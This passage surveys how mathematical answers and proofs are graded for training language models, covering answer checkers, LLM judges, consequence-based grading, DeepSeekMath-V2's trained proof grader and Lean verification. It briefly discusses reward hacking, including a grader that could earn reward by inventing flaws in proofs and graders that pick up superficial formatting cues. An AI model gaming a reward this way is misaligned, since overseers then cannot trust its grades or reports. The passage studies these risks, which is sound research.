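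The process also takes a lot of compute. Each examination uses about 8,300 tokens, so choosing from 128 solutions takes more than a million tokens per problem, whereas a scalar reward model processes each solution once. Zhang and colleagues used their judge to select and revise solutions but did not train a policy against it, so its resistance to reward hacking is unknown.

### When the checker is wrong or missing

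The designs handle a faulty or missing checker differently.

| Design | Checker rejects a right answer | Checker accepts a wrong answer | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | No reward for correctness | Full reward for correctness | The task needs a learned reward or drops out of training |
| Addition | The learned score can make up for it | The learned score can offset it | The learned score decides |
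| HERO | The answer ranks below every accepted one | The answer ranks above every rejected one | The reward model's ranking decides |
| Tool-using judge | No effect in use, but errors can enter its training labels | No effect in use, but errors can enter its training labels | Works as usual |

Adding the reward model's score to the checker's is the only one of these methods that can override the checker. It can also override correct rejections, because a reward model can't distinguish them from the checker's mistakes. HERO can rank a wrongly rejected answer first among the rejected ones, but if the checker has accepted another answer, training will usually still make the policy less likely to produce the rejected one.

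How much this matters depends on the kind of answer. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. Their examples of wrongly rejected answers include −4in where the reference has −4ni, and a formula that uses m instead of n as its counting variable.

They also collected cases where Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, and had people decide which was right. Of the 168 cases on which two annotators agreed, o3 was right in 94% and Math-Verify in 6%. The sample contains only disagreements, so Math-Verify's overall error rate must be much lower than 94%. The published figures imply that Math-Verify wrongly accepted 88 answers and wrongly rejected 70, so HERO's finding of no false positives does not hold for all kinds of answers.

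Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three checkers that each compared its answers with a reference. The table shows average scores on tests that include objects, numbers and multiple-choice questions.

| Checker used in training | Problems with mostly numerical answers | Problems with mathematical objects as answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| Small language model trained to compare answers | 29.9% | 9.5% |
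| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted to compare answers | 30.5% | 31.8% |

*The policy scored 13.3% before training.*

The choice of checker hardly mattered for numerical answers, but it determined whether training worked for mathematical objects. The policy trained with the small model got worse, even though that model had matched people's verdicts in 83% of the disputed cases. GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage here because it had also written the problems and their reference answers, but even a prompted Qwen3-4B matched people's verdicts in 92% of the cases.

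Improving the checker is therefore an alternative to adding a reward model, as an experiment in Tao and colleagues' appendix suggests. They replaced Math-Verify with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot prompted to compare answers. The policy trained on easily checked problems then scored 62.5% on the hard-to-check tests, compared with 57.1% with Math-Verify and 66.3% with HERO. The better checker achieved more than half of HERO's gain without a reward model, and it came within a point of HERO when training used the mixed problems.

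That remedy still requires a reference answer. For problems without one, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a language model to reason about and compare several candidate answers, rewarding its verdicts on problems whose answers had been checked. They report that policies trained against this judge did better than those trained against scalar reward models or rule-based checkers, and that the judge worked better when trained on the policy's own answers than on other models'.

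## Grading written proofs, where there is no final answer to compare

Answer checkers and majority voting both need a final answer, and a proof doesn't have one. Every attempt ends with the statement to be proved, so valid and invalid proofs end the same way. A grader has to judge the steps, and a single bad step can invalidate the proof.

### A true statement with an invalid proof

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that if a² divides b², then a divides b, where a and b are positive integers. A language model might write:

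> Let p be any prime factor of a. Then p divides a², and a² divides b², so p divides b². Since p is prime, it divides b. Every prime factor of a therefore divides b, and so a divides b.

The statement is true and everything before the last step is correct, but the last step is invalid because it does not account for how many times each prime occurs. For example, every prime factor of 4 divides 2, yet 4 does not divide 2. A valid proof would compare these counts. If a prime p occurs e times in a and f times in b, then 2e ≤ 2f, so e ≤ f.

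If a² divides b³, a does not have to divide b. For example, 8² divides 4³, since both are 64, but 8 does not divide 4. The flawed argument would still conclude that a divides b, which exposes its gap. Counting prime factors gives only 2e ≤ 3f, where e and f are the exponents of a prime in a and b, and this allows e = 3 and f = 2.

Flawed reasoning is also common when a problem does have a final answer. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts read contest-problem solutions that had already passed an answer check. Requiring a valid proof as well reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 8% but o3's by almost 30%.

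### Judging a solution by what it helps to solve

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, built a grader around related questions. They show a language model, the solver, a hard problem Q with one candidate solution C as a worked example. The solver then attempts related problems whose answers are known. The candidate's score, which they call its consequence-based utility, is

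U(C) = the average, over related problems Q*, of P(solver answers Q* correctly | Q, C).

They estimate it from 64 attempts, reasoning that the solver can reuse the method in a correct solution, while a wrong solution misleads it.

Mathematicians wrote 70 research-level problems for the study and up to two related problems for each. Each original problem came with one solution by an expert and nine by language models (four correct and five wrong). Reviewers checked both the final answer and the derivation. One problem reduces to counting the "left cells" of an algebraic structure called the Coxeter group of type D₈, which has 11,504 of them. A wrong solution makes the same reduction but then counts a different kind of object and gets 170. A related problem is the same question for type E₇, where a solver that copies the mistake will again count the wrong objects.

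| Grader | Top-ranked solution correct | AUC | Expert solution scored above the average wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-72B (mathematics reward model) | 8.2% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (mathematics reward model) | 36.9% | 34.1% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 49B (generative reward model) | 43.5% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Nemotron 235B (generative reward model) | 65.4% | 67.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B as judge | 72.1% | 69.0% | 52.9% |
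| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 67.2% | 71.4% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-30B as judge | 61.3% | 65.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 62.6% | 69.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, consequence-based | 74.6% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, consequence-based | 76.3% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, consequence-based | 75.8% | 76.2% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, consequence-based | 73.4% | 71.4% | 81.4% |

*AUC here is the pairwise accuracy on solutions to the same problem.*

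The two mathematics reward models did much worse than guessing. AceMath-72B, which beat majority voting on ordinary problems, scored a wrong solution above a correct one about four times in five. Son and colleagues attribute this to computing power, since these models read each solution once while the other graders made 64 attempts. But a scalar reward model gives a solution the same score every time, so repeated readings would not have helped. The experts' terse style explains only part of the result, because even if AceMath ranked every expert solution last, the correct solutions by language models would have won only about a quarter of their comparisons. The researchers also had to extend the reward models' context windows to fit long solutions, which may have distorted the scores.

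None of these graders is a scalar chat reward model. The closest are Nvidia's two generative reward models, which write a critique and rate the response's helpfulness. The larger one came close to the LLM judges on AUC but usually scored the expert's solution below the average score for wrong solutions.

Using the same language model as a solver instead of a judge raised AUC by 2 to 10 points. To see why, Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above average as a judge but below average by the consequence-based method. About 71% skipped steps that a reader would need, 69% contained incorrect reasoning, and 31% relied on a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions. The sample includes only cases where the consequence-based method did better, so it can't be used to identify the kinds of error that method misses.

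All the problems had short final answers, which the researchers needed for labelling, so this is not a pure test of grading proofs. They left out majority voting because the validity of research often can't be reduced to one answer. Voting would also have had an unfair advantage, since half of the ten solutions to each problem were correct and shared an answer.

The method also works only within a certain range of difficulty. On a set of easier contest problems, GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time when it acted as a judge and 85.6% with the consequence-based method, probably because the solver could answer the related problems whatever example it was given. Finding related problems with reliable answers can also be nearly as hard as solving the original, according to Son and colleagues. And a solution with a sound method and one slip might help the solver as much as a correct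 one, so a high score does not guarantee that every step is correct.

### How often automatic graders agree with experts

Direct evidence comes from collections of proofs that experts have graded. The Open Proof Corpus has 5,062 proofs by six language models, mostly for high-school olympiad problems. Thirteen judges, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' olympiad selection, marked each proof correct or incorrect. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If their errors are independent, each judge is wrong about 5% of the time.

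On 292 of these proofs, GPT-5's verdicts matched the experts' 89.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 85.4% and GPT-4.1's 61.4%. Only 36% of the proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 64%. Dekoninck and colleagues also found that most models were worse at judging their own proofs. For example, o3 graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with at least 84.8% for every other model's proofs.

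A model can score well on this test without understanding proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny classifier on numerical summaries of each problem and proof, and it scored 75.3%, better than Claude Sonnet 4. They traced this to imbalances in the data. Language models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with a row of dashes. A scalar reward model could use the same clues.

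If a grader's verdict is used as a reward, accepting invalid proofs is a greater danger than rejecting valid ones. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with several prompts on 204 proofs from 2025 olympiads, few of which were correct. With a general prompt, the judge accepted nearly every valid proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were valid. With a stricter prompt, 58% of the proofs it accepted were valid, and it still accepted 87% of the valid proofs.

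With a third prompt, training on expert verdicts raised the same figure from 23% to 54%. But on a set of solutions with final answers, half of them right, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge had mainly learned to be stricter and to spot poor proof style, such as missing justifications.

Requiring several judges to agree filters out more invalid proofs but also rejects more valid ones. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested three judges on 435 proofs, 94 of which experts had judged valid. The published rates imply that a majority vote accepted 77 valid proofs and 21 invalid ones. Requiring all three judges to agree reduced those counts to 55 valid and 7 invalid. On research-level lemmas, *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that experts confirmed 67% to 83% of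 the proofs an LLM judge had accepted, though they reviewed only 44.

### What a marking scheme adds

Those 435 proofs come from ProofBench, which Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Experts graded each proof from 0 to 7, as olympiads do. A language model had drafted a marking scheme for each problem, listing what earns and loses points. The next table shows how far automatic grades were from the experts' on average, depending on what the automatic grader saw besides the problem and the proof.

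| Grader | Nothing else | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every grader more than the reference solution did. Without either, o3 gave weak proofs (those the experts graded 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 points too many. But the experts used the same schemes, and o3 did worse when the researchers gave it different ones, so some of the improvement comes from having the experts' division of points rather than from finding more errors. That would explain why a reference solution hardly changed the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus, where GPT-5 went from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3 from 83.1% to 85.9%.

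Fine-grained scores are useful for choosing the best of several proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. A grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" chose proofs that averaged 2.48 points. The best grader, which took the median of five o3 grades and saw both the reference solution and the marking scheme, chose proofs that averaged 4.14. Always choosing the best proof would have given an average of 4.62.

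An automatic grader can agree closely with experts on average grades and still grade individual proofs poorly. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a Gemini-based grader reference solutions and guidelines, then compared its average grades for 14 language models with those from experts. The correlations were 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. In a separate test, graders without reference solutions or guidelines sorted 1,000 individual solutions into four categories, and the best grader matched the experts only 54.0% of the time. Average grades are adequate for ranking models, but reinforcement learning needs accurate grades for individual proofs because it rewards each one separately.

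More recent models still fall short of human graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 graded solutions. Agreement between two experts' grades, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.76. Every language model they tested with standard methods scored below 0.70 when given a reference and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 when given neither.

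This study also used two chat reward models, the 2024 Skywork-Reward 8B and ArmoRM, but neither scored the proofs directly. An LLM judge graded each proof 16 times, and a reward model picked the best of the 16 gradings.

| LLM judge | One grading | Majority vote | Skywork-Reward's choice | ArmoRM's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
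| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

*Agreement with the expert grades, as weighted kappa.*

The reward models' choices never agreed with the experts more than the majority vote did, and seldom more than a single grading did. With only 48 solutions, the small differences mean little. None of these studies had a scalar chat reward model grade proofs directly, so they don't measure how well one would do.

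### Training a proof grader

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to grade proofs without a reference solution, then used its grades as the reward for a model that writes them. The process had five steps:

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had a language model write solutions. Experts graded a sample as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed.
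2. They trained a grader to list a proof's problems and then give a grade s′. If the expert's grade was s, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.
3. The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. Experts therefore graded its critiques, and the team trained a second grader on these marks to check whether the flaws were real. They multiplied the first grader's reward by this check. The average quality of its critiques, as measured by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its grades.
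4. They trained the proof writer with the grader's score as the main reward. The writer also had to assess its own proof.
5. As the writer improved, its new proofs became harder to grade, so the team used them to retrain the grader.

If the output has the right format, the writer's reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m,

where s is now the trained grader's score, s′ is the writer's own, and m is the quality of the self-assessment. Suppose a proof deserves 0. A writer that admits this and describes the flaws accurately earns 0.24, while one that claims a perfect proof earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

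To label new proofs for the retraining, the team generated many critiques of each proof and had the model check whether the reported flaws were real. If enough of the critiques with the lowest grade passed this check, that grade became the label. If no critique found a real flaw, the label was 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

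The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the trained grader's scores. The results required a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one proof passed all 64 checks.

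A learned grader can therefore support training on proofs. This one learned from expert grades, reasoned before scoring and kept learning from the writer's latest proofs. An ordinary chat reward model does none of these. The study includes no run with a chat reward model or a fixed grader, so it can't show which difference matters most.

### What Lean certifies

A formal proof checker such as Lean is unaffected by how persuasive a proof is. In Lean, the flawed divisibility proof would have to include a proof that a divides b whenever every prime factor of a divides b. That claim is false, so Lean would reject any attempt to prove it.

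Learned graders are poor substitutes for this check. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs 250 correct Lean proofs with incorrect versions, some of which differ by a single small change. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the correct proof higher in 70.1% of pairs. Skywork-Critic-70B, a judge trained on preference data, did so in 39.2%, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which writes Lean proofs, in 13.7%. Ties counted as failures, so scores below 50% don't necessarily mean a model preferred the incorrect proofs. Ulusan and colleagues still see a use for learned scores in rewarding partial progress during training.

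AI models used to prove far fewer problems in formal languages than in ordinary prose. In a 2025 comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid English proofs for almost 83% of a set of Putnam problems, while the best formal model they compared solved less than 19% of the benchmark. A year later, an internal OpenAI system settled a Millennium Prize problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a written proof and a Lean version.

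A human still has to check that the Lean file defines the equations, a smooth flow and a singularity the way mathematicians meant them, because small choices can change a statement. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 unless the author specifies integers.

The Lean proof also doesn't verify the written one. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's two proofs do not correspond. If the formal statement faithfully expresses the problem, the Lean proof is still enough to establish the result. But a mismatch would matter to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or use it as a correct example when training a grader.

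Hansen also proves that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. This result rules out a procedure that always translates faithfully, but it does not establish how often translations go wrong in practice. For a single theorem, a specialist can compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem without reading the formal proof.
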